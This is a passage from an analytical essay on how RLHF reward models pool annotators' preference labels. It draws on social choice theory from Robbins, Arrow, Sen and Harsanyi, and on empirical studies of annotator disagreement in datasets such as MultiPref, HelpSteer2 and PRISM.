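We might instead treat the labels as votes with equal weight. If the gentle answer wins seven to three, the three in the minority were not mistaken. Nobody has to assume that answers have a true quality, but the developer has to decide who can vote. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) contrasts elections, which have a fixed set of voters and options, with reward models, which have to predict preferences over prompts and answers that nobody judged. When one annotator labels each pair, each vote has a single voter, and the reward model generalizes from her choice to similar answers. The 40 or so InstructGPT contractors would be voting on behalf of all the model's users, who had no part in choosing them.

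The last reading treats a label as an application of the developer's standard, so the majority's choice is not necessarily correct. If the guidelines ask for candid criticism, the three annotators who chose the blunt answer were right and the other seven were wrong. This reading requires annotators to understand the standard in the same way and set aside their own taste, and it makes the developer responsible for the standard's content. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. According to Lambert, buyers and vendors agree on detailed instructions that are normally kept inside the lab, and it remains an open question whether annotators follow these or their own values. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

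Developers seldom have to choose a reading, because the same loss works for all three. They would need to choose one to decide how to treat the three minority labels. A developer who is measuring quality would look for careless annotators and give their labels less weight. One who is counting votes would have no right to discount anyone's label, and one who is applying a standard would compare the labels with an expert's.

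### From counting votes to moving the policy

A seven-to-three vote counts each person equally, however much she cares, so it doesn't compare people's utilities. Many people accept this as a fair way to settle a disagreement. Training introduces the comparison when it converts the vote count into a score gap and uses that gap to set how far the policy moves.

Suppose annotators compare answers to two prompts. On a request for a recipe, 95% slightly prefer the answer that gives the oven temperature in Celsius first. On a request for help replying to an estranged brother, 70% strongly prefer one answer and 30% slightly prefer the other. Suppose also that the starting model is 10,000 times more likely to write the minority's answer in both cases, and that the KL penalty weight, β, is 0.1. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 6 trillion on the recipe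 prompt, so the policy almost always gives Celsius first. On the other prompt, it multiplies those odds by only about 4,800, so the policy still writes the minority's answer about twice as often as the one that 70% strongly prefer.

A simple majority rule would have picked the majority's answer in both cases and ignored the margin. The training objective instead sums rewards over all prompts with the same penalty weight, so it uses the votes cardinally, treating one unit of log-odds as worth the same on every prompt. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also notes, the order of the answers alone doesn't generally determine the policy under a KL penalty. Halpern and colleagues add that when the penalty is weak, an error in combining people's judgements may look minor in the reward model but become large in the policy.

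A developer could defend this use of the margin without mentioning welfare, by arguing that a 95% majority is stronger evidence of quality than a 70% majority and so justifies a larger change. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on treating labels as measurements. Someone who treats them as votes has to explain why a larger majority on one prompt should change the policy more than a smaller majority on another, when the people in the smaller majority may care more.

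### What economists have said about comparing people

Economists debated the same problem long before reward models existed. Lionel Robbins gave the classic sceptical statement in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Some of his contemporaries argued that moving income from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Robbins replied that an extra pound matters less to a given person as she gets richer, but that this doesn't justify comparing her satisfaction with another person's. He argued that we can observe which things someone prefers and how she would trade them off, but we can't learn by observation or introspection how the size of her satisfaction compares with someone else's.

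In a 1938 note in the *Economic Journal*, Robbins retold a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could find no scientific demonstration that would refute him. He thought people could still make such comparisons and should treat everyone as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical principle. For preference labels, his argument suggests that equal weights may be right, but that no quantity of labels could show that they are.

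Kenneth Arrow asked how much a group can decide without comparing satisfactions at all. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he took the position that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, so his rules could use only each person's ranking. He looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. In the form now standard, his theorem shows that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

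- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, whatever they think of C.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Simple majority voting can fail to produce a ranking because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. If three annotators rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

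A reward model gives each answer a number, so its ranking can't form a circle, but it violates the condition about C instead. When each pair is compared equally often, a model trained on these three annotators' labels gives all three answers the same score. If the developer removes C from the dataset and retrains the model, A scores 0.69 above B, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

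Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) how much depends on Arrow's decision to exclude comparisons. Sen let a rule use utility numbers, and then asked which changes in those numbers should make no difference. Suppose answer a gives Carla three units more than b, and gives Dev two units less. The sum favours a. If we record Dev's utility in units half the size, his loss becomes four and the sum favours b. When each person's unit is arbitrary, a rule that respects this can't use the sum. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility survives if every person has a precise cardinal scale but nothing connects one scale to another. More comparability makes more rules available:

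| What we can compare across people | Example of a rule this allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even if each person has a cardinal scale | Nothing that escapes Arrow's theorem |
| Who is better or worse off | Choose the option whose worst-off person is best off |
| The size of gains and losses | Choose the option with the largest sum of utilities |
| Both | Either of these rules, or a mixture |

Therefore, even if each annotator gave finer ratings, the developer would still need a reason to believe that one annotator's unit equals another's before adding their ratings together.

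Sen also thought that welfare comparisons between people could be partial, rather than either exact or impossible. We can say that total welfare fell when Rome burned and Nero fiddled, even if we don't know exactly how his pleasure compares with each Roman's suffering. Suppose we are confident only that Dev's unit is worth between half and twice as much as Carla's. If Carla gains five units and Dev loses two, the sum favours Carla's answer, because Dev's loss is worth at most four of her units. If she gains only three, his loss could be worth more or less than her gain, so we can't tell which answer the sum favours. A pooled reward gives an exact difference between the answers in both cases.

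John Harsanyi made the best-known case for adding utilities in a 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that each individual chooses rationally among gambles, in the sense of maximising expected utility, and that the group's preferences should meet the same standard. He also assumed that the group should respect unanimous preferences. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

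U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply Dev's utility by ten and divide his weight by ten, the sum is unchanged, so the interpersonal comparison depends entirely on the choice of weights. Harsanyi used a second argument to make that comparison: someone judging impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes, which leads to equal weights on utilities in a common unit. Unlike Robbins, he thought we can make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place, relying on the psychology people share.

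Harsanyi's argument suits language models in one respect, because a policy is a gamble over answers. *The Sign Estimator* accordingly takes the average of users' utilities as what a reward model should learn. But Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles, such as the coin toss that separated Ana from Ben. Bradley-Terry scores come from inconsistency in choices between two answers, with no gamble involved, so the two scales need not agree. His theorem therefore gives a reason to want a sum of utilities, but it doesn't show that a pooled reward is such a sum.

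Maximizing the sum of utilities can also be challenged as a goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but for a pair of people, one from each half, the product of utilities, which economists call Nash welfare, is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. Ranking answers by product also doesn't depend on anyone's unit, since multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person.

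### The practical reasons for pooling

Developers seldom cite Harsanyi when they pool labels. They have practical reasons, and these justify less than they might seem to.

One reason is that most pairs have only one label. Nobody can estimate each annotator's opinion of each answer from data this sparse, so a model has to combine information across people. This is a good reason to train one network on everyone's labels but a poor reason to delete the annotator's identity, because the network could take identity as an input, and OpenAI had recorded it. How much this would help depends on how many labels each person gives. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent between two answers can't be distinguished from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

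Another reason is that the developer must ship one default model. When users don't state what they want, the model still has to answer, and any answer favours some people over others, so the developer has to combine preferences somehow. The need for a single default doesn't determine how to combine them. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical question here, and list an average utility, a utility for each subgroup, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate as candidates. A single model can also give different people different answers when the prompt contains information about them.

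Human labels are expensive, which favours using every label to estimate the same thing. Recording who gave each label costs almost nothing, but collecting enough labels from each person to learn how they differ is expensive. Liu and colleagues describe methods that save money by choosing which comparisons to ask for. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins, so a label on an evenly matched pair is about five times as informative as one on a 95-to-5 pair. Some methods also choose whom to ask, and favour annotators with high sharpness. This is efficient if everyone shares one reward, but otherwise the procedure may stop selecting people whose tastes differ from the majority's, because their labels look like noise.

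The remaining reason is that giving every label the same weight seems fair, but it doesn't give every person the same influence. An annotator who labels 2,000 pairs has twice the weight of one who labels 1,000. Even with equal numbers of labels, a consistent person has more influence than an inconsistent one. Suppose Carla prefers a to b by one unit and Emil prefers b to a by one unit, on a common scale, but Carla chooses more consistently, with a sharpness of 2 to Emil's 0.5. Carla chooses a 88% of the time and Emil chooses b 62% of the time. The pooled labels favour a by 63% to 37%, even though the two preferences are equally strong.

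Giving annotators equal weight may also be the wrong aim. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider annotators who judge whether an answer is harmful. If most of them are insensitive to a certain form of discrimination, equal weights will train the model to be insensitive to it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. This argument is strong if the labels are meant to measure harm, but weaker if they are votes, because then someone has to justify giving some voters more weight than others.

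### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to aligning a model with preferences at all, whether one person's or a population's. They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but can't replace them. Two people may choose the same answer for incompatible reasons. One person's values may also be incommensurable, meaning that she has no set rate for trading, say, honesty against kindness, and scoring her choices with a single number imposes one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards in narrow settings where people do weigh their values against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

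Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators who judge how well an answer follows an instruction are making a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement rather than reporting what they would want as users. Someone can similarly judge a knife to be good without wanting one. Such judgements can differ from what would benefit the annotator and from what she thinks best overall. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, most may say yes. Pooling their answers would give a fair estimate of their immediate enjoyment, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the model should write the stories, because it leaves out the copyright holders' claims.

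*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that RLHF treats all feedback uniformly, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the labels stay fixed while users and their circumstances change.

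Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, admits that some choices are hard, respects the person's values and refuses to harm others. The people affected would negotiate each system's standards. A model could still use preference labels as data for learning those standards.

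People may also disagree about the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that people who disagree can each use their own standards where a system hardly affects outsiders. They also expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. That seems plausible for broad rules, such as not helping someone harm others.

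I think the best reply would begin by accepting their description of the labels. A broad standard doesn't decide individual cases. Two annotators who both want a good assistant may still disagree about whether it should be blunt about a poem, and training requires an answer. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about methods in which a model judges answers by a written "constitution". Writing the constitution already involves combining people's preferences over principles, and someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. A negotiated standard therefore moves some of the comparison from the labels to the drafting of the rules, where people can see and argue about it, but leaves the rest in the labels.

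However, the reply doesn't support the usual interpretation of a pooled reward. If annotators are applying a standard, their labels don't measure how much the answers benefit users, and the sum of their scores isn't a sum of anyone's welfare. Pooling is then justified to the extent that annotators understand the standard in the same way and the standard determines how to label the cases they judge.

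## How often do annotators disagree, and is the disagreement noise?

If annotators shared one ranking and one criterion, they would disagree only when one of them made a mistake. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time, but a raw rate like this is hard to interpret because people also agree by chance. Suppose two annotators compare answers from a strong model and a weak one, and each independently picks the strong model's answer 90% of the time. Both would pick the strong model on 81% of pairs and the weak one on 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. An observed rate of 86% would then be only slightly better than chance. If they picked each model half of the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and 86% would be well above it.

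### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the example, 86% agreement gives a kappa of 0.22 in the first case and 0.72 in the second.

Many datasets also record whether an answer was slightly or much better. Plain kappa counts "slightly better" against "much better" as a full disagreement, just like two opposite choices. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale:

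κ = 1 − (average squared distance between two people's labels for the same pair) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", neighbouring labels have a squared distance of 1 and the two extremes have a squared distance of 16. If the average squared distance is 3 between two labels for the same pair and 4 between labels matched at random, kappa is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Using squared distances assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, which is already a cardinal assumption.

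When both sets of labels have the same distribution, weighted kappa equals the correlation between them. A kappa of 0.25 then means that about a quarter of the variation in labels comes from differences between pairs that annotators recognise in common. The other three quarters come from whatever makes people label the same pair differently. Neither kappa nor a raw agreement rate can separate these causes. Kappa also depends on which pairs the developers chose, since adding pairs with one obviously bad answer raises it even if people judge no differently.

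### Two datasets with several annotators per pair

To study disagreement directly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Two ordinary crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that the experts had a graduate degree in a relevant field. Each annotator could call one answer significantly or slightly better, or declare a tie. About a quarter of the labels are ties.

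NVIDIA built HelpSteer2 with about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Three to five of them scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant preference.

One study called a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs set aside for testing and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2.

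These shares are less informative than they look, because the chance that at least one annotator dissents grows with the number of annotators. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 16% of the time, the error rate that would explain InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate. At least one annotator would then dissent on half of the pairs with four annotators, and on 40% with three. This rough comparison ignores ties and slight preferences, but it shows that a contested share of 39% could come entirely from mistakes.

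*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, also reports much higher kappas. Kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 in the first batch of labels to 0.706 and finally to 0.791. Clearer guidelines account for some of the rise. The team settled doubtful cases with its vendor, such as how to judge helpfulness when a request is unclear, so some of the early disagreement probably came from annotators interpreting the task differently.

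Selection also accounts for some of the agreement. Wang and colleagues collected up to five labels per answer and kept the three that agreed most, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and then dropped about 10% of the samples because their scores were too far apart. About half of all annotations never reached the published dataset. Keeping the labels that agree most raises kappa even if the labels contain no information. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, so keeping three matching labels would turn pure noise into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it means that the kappa of 0.791 measures agreement among the labels that were kept, not among all the labels collected. The team didn't filter more strictly partly because they recognised that differences can stem from individual preferences.

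### What people disagreed about

To find the causes of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted them into ten categories. Three of them then independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories the same way. A pair could belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Likely source of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
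|---|---|---|
| The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
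| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common category of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word one was better. Disagreements about how to refuse appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests.

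Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and that over 75% involve factors such as style or how annotators read an unclear request. I think their coding doesn't fully support these conclusions. The samples are small, and even with 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The coders agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for the full set of categories. They also inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. When two answers differ in length, people may disagree about them for another reason. The coders examined only contested pairs, so the shares don't show whether differences in length are rarer among pairs on which everyone agreed.

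The last category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others. It doesn't cover slips by annotators, such as clicking the wrong button or skimming the text. Those slips leave no trace in the answers, so the coders would have put the pair in another category. The coding therefore can't support an upper limit on carelessness, although *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the contested cases.

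### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give similar scores to two answers when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, some on each pair's majority choice and others on every individual label. The table gives the average win probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

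| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Each MultiPref pair has four labels, so the more popular answer in a contested pair can get at most three. A well-calibrated model would be much less confident on contested pairs than on pairs where no annotator dissented, but the trained models were about equally confident on both. Training on all the labels instead of the majority's choice made the models less confident overall but hardly helped them distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones.

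The fitted score gap should reflect the balance of votes if many people judge each pair, as in the earlier example with 100 comparisons. A reward model that generalises from a few labels per pair to new answers can evidently lose information about that balance. These models were small, were trained on about 10,000 pairs, and predicted only 65% to 68% of individual labels. Larger models may do better.

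AI judges also often picked a winner when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge picked one in 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on, although on HelpSteer2 the rates were 57% and 65%. This matters for models that refuse or ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 prompts in a public benchmark that their method rated most divisive. In 21 of them, one model complied and another refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred the one that complied.

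Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single number. A difference of less than 0.5 between the rewards of two answers counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger difference as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label matches its share in the data.

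Suppose A's mean reward is one point above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and the two rewards vary independently, the model predicts that 96% of people will prefer A and the rest will see a tie. If both standard deviations are 1, it predicts that 64% will prefer A, 22% will see a tie and 14% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model can predict a closer vote by narrowing the gap between the two rewards, but then it can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds about equally good from two that divide people.

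Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model detected contested pairs using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the distributional one 0.62. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the share of annotators giving each score reached 0.65, against 0.49 for the best ordinary model. The distributional model predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as the ordinary one.

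An AUROC of 0.62 is a weak signal, since the model ranks the two pairs wrongly 38% of the time. But it shows that disagreement is partly predictable from the text, so it does not come only from random slips spread evenly over all pairs. The disagreement could still come from error, because some pairs are harder to judge and people make more mistakes on them.

### Crowd workers against experts

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts labeled each pair, so comparing the two groups tests whether a developer would get different labels by hiring different people. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes this comparison. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, so a group often has no majority. To avoid an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with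 each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor because pairs on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. Across all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking ties within a pool. Similarly, on 246 items from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the test's creators and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

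The 9.2% reversal rate shows that a label can depend on who happened to give it, but it doesn't establish whether expertise matters. Annotators with the same standard could produce a similar rate through random errors. If there were no ties and each of the four annotators independently erred 18% of the time, each pool would sometimes be unanimously wrong, and the two pools would name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both were unanimous. One could test whether expertise matters by regrouping the same four people into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and counting the reversals again, but Jha doesn't report this comparison.

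Jha also found that crowd and expert labels differed about as often when the two models that wrote the answers were closely matched (48%) as when they were far apart (51%). If disagreement were simply noise of the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes, people should disagree most when two answers are close in quality. The result is at most suggestive evidence against that explanation, because a model's average quality is only a rough guide to how good a particular answer is.

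When Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by their win rates, the expert labels and the crowd labels produced the same order. The two groups could still have disagreed on many individual comparisons, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If a model appears in 3,000 comparisons and switching from expert to crowd labels turns 150 of its wins into losses and 150 of its losses into wins, its win rate stays the same. A reward model learns from each label separately, so these reversals don't cancel out in its training.

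The reversals didn't cancel perfectly, so switching pools changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two models swap ranks if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The six models covered a range of about 20 points. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would be 86%. With 20 models, it would be over 99.9%.

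Jha checked the formula by redrawing the items at random many times and rebuilding both leaderboards. At least one model moved in 28% of the redraws, which matches the formula's figure for six evenly spaced models. But the real models are unevenly spaced, with two only 0.8 points apart. Jha gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping, and applying the formula to all the real gaps gives about 60% for the whole leaderboard, so the match with 28% looks like a coincidence. This makes the exact probabilities for larger leaderboards doubtful. The general argument still holds, because more models in the same range means smaller gaps. A leaderboard also counts as changed if just two neighbours swap, which may matter little to someone choosing a model.

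### Differences by person, topic and country

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain mostly everyday requests. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreement where they most expected it. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, and asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two on something related to their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the person rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and they produced 8,011 conversations in total.

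The ranking of the models changed with the topic and with who rated them. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, Llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be sampling noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings of the top models.

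In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if all four were equally popular. The choice of raters also mattered. When Kirk and colleagues chose a model using ratings from 100 white Americans instead of a representative sample of 100 Americans, the average rating across the population was slightly higher, but people who weren't white were worse off.

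PRISM can't show how often two people disagree about the same pair of answers, because everyone wrote their own prompts and received their own answers. If two groups rank the models differently, they may want different things or may have asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues found a few clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and the two groups' preferences between models still differed. However, the models' replies could also vary between conversations.

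A later survey by researchers at Meta and their collaborators, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), solved this problem by showing everyone the same answers. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 60 everyday prompts, the researchers prepared three answers, two reflecting opposite values and one balanced between them, and added a standard answer from a Llama model. Each person chose a favourite answer for 20 prompts. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, either traditional against secular values or security against self-expression.

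In all five countries, most people's average choices lay near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values, so a person's country doesn't reliably predict which answer they will choose. The 21 language models in the same study varied much less. Their English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people scored within the models' range.

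The spread among people includes some noise. Each person's score on a scale comes from only about seven choices, if the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales. Someone who chose at random among the three prepared answers would score 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Even if everyone in a country chose at random, there would therefore be people in all four groups. To measure how much of the spread is stable, one could test whether a person's choices on half of their prompts predict their choices on the other half.

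The survey also shows why ordinary preference data may understate differences in values. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, as is common practice, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Annotators who would disagree about religion can't show it if all the answers they compare are secular. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, compared with four in MultiPref, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. Its disagreement rates aren't directly comparable with MultiPref's, because Community Alignment was designed to offer people contrasting values.

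### What repeated labels would show

Xu and colleagues distinguish annotation errors, such as a misclick or a misunderstood instruction, from legitimate variation that comes from ambiguous tasks and differences between people. Developers can reduce errors with training and clearer guidelines, but Xu and colleagues think they should preserve legitimate variation. It is hard to tell the two apart from the labels.

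Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, selected HelpSteer2 items on which at least two annotators opposed the majority, because carelessness is a less likely explanation when more than one person dissents. Carelessness could still produce such splits. If five annotators each err independently 16% of the time, they will split three to two on about 18% of pairs.

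A better test is to show the same person the same pair again, after enough time for her to forget her first choice. If disagreement is random error, she will contradict herself as often as she contradicts other people. If it comes from taste, she will repeat her choice and still disagree with them. Suppose two different people agree on 73% of pairs, and all annotators make independent errors at the same rate on every pair:

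| How often a person repeats her own choice | Error rate per label | Pairs on which two people's real preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 16% | 0% |
| 85% | 8% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% | 27% |

All three rows produce the same agreement between people, so no number of single labels from different annotators would show which row is true without further assumptions.

Standard preference datasets don't include these repeated labels. Even in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people labeled each item, each person labeled it only once. Having the same people label a few hundred pairs again would cost little compared with collecting a full dataset.

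Until then, an annotator's labels on other pairs can partly substitute. If someone consistently prefers short answers where others prefer long ones, their earlier choices will predict their later ones better than the pooled data do, whereas random errors won't help predict later choices. This method requires many labels from each person and a record of who gave them. By Zhang, Wang and colleagues' count, MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 pairs each on average, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM.

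Either method would separate random error from stable differences between people, but stable differences don't always come from taste. An annotator who thinks "helpful" means "thorough" will prefer the longer answer both times, and her labels will look the same as those of someone who enjoys reading long answers.

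## Do annotators answer the same question?

Suppose a user writes that her father has just died and asks what to do about his pension. One answer lists the forms and deadlines, and another mainly offers condolences. Two annotators, Farah and Gil, would both want the list if they were in her place. Farah labels the list more helpful because she takes "helpful" to mean informative. Gil takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so he chooses the condolences. They want the same thing from a model but give opposite labels because they have different frames, or understandings of the task.

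In the ICML paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the same ambiguity to argue that differing values and differing frames need different remedies. If annotators have different values, a developer might train a model that adapts to each person. If they only read the criterion differently, the developer should fix the question instead, because a model adapted to Gil's labels would offer him condolences when he wanted the list.

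Values and frames can be hard to separate. Gil may read "helpful" as "supportive" because he thinks people need support most. Narrower questions would help separate the two. If Farah and Gil agree on which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which they would rather receive, but disagree on which is more helpful, then they are interpreting "helpful" differently.

### Testing for measurement invariance

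A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, define this more precisely as requiring that people who are equal on what the question is meant to measure be equally likely to give each response, whichever group they belong to. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives an example from research on depression, the statement "the child cries easily". A 19-year-old man who cries easily is more likely to be depressed than a 6-year-old girl who does, so the same response means something different for each of them.

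Groups can also answer an invariant question differently because they differ in the trait it measures. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) therefore compare people from different groups who have similar levels of that trait.

Suppose a developer hires 200 annotators from each of two vendors and wants to know whether the two groups interpret "more helpful" the same way. Each annotator first sees 20 pairs of answers and picks the one she would rather receive from each pair. At Vendor 1, 150 annotators usually pick the more detailed answer, and at Vendor 2, 150 usually pick the warmer one. All 400 then say which answer is "more helpful" in two new pairs. The table shows the share who choose the detailed answer.

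| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Question about a tax form** | | |
| People who usually want warmth | 20% | 20% |
| People who usually want detail | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone | 65% | 35% |
| **Question from a bereaved user** | | |
| People who usually want warmth | 60% | 20% |
| People who usually want detail | 90% | 60% |
| Everyone | 82.5% | 30% |

On the tax question, the vendors differ by 30 points overall, but people with the same taste respond alike at both vendors, so taste explains the whole difference. On the bereavement question, the odds of choosing the detailed answer are six times as high at Vendor 1 within each taste group. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard test, combines the odds ratios from the taste groups into a single estimate. Logistic regression can also detect cases where the ratio changes with taste. Neither method shows why the vendors differ. Wallin and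 Huang treat a flagged question as a reason to inspect its content, which here might mean asking annotators at both vendors what they thought "helpful" meant.

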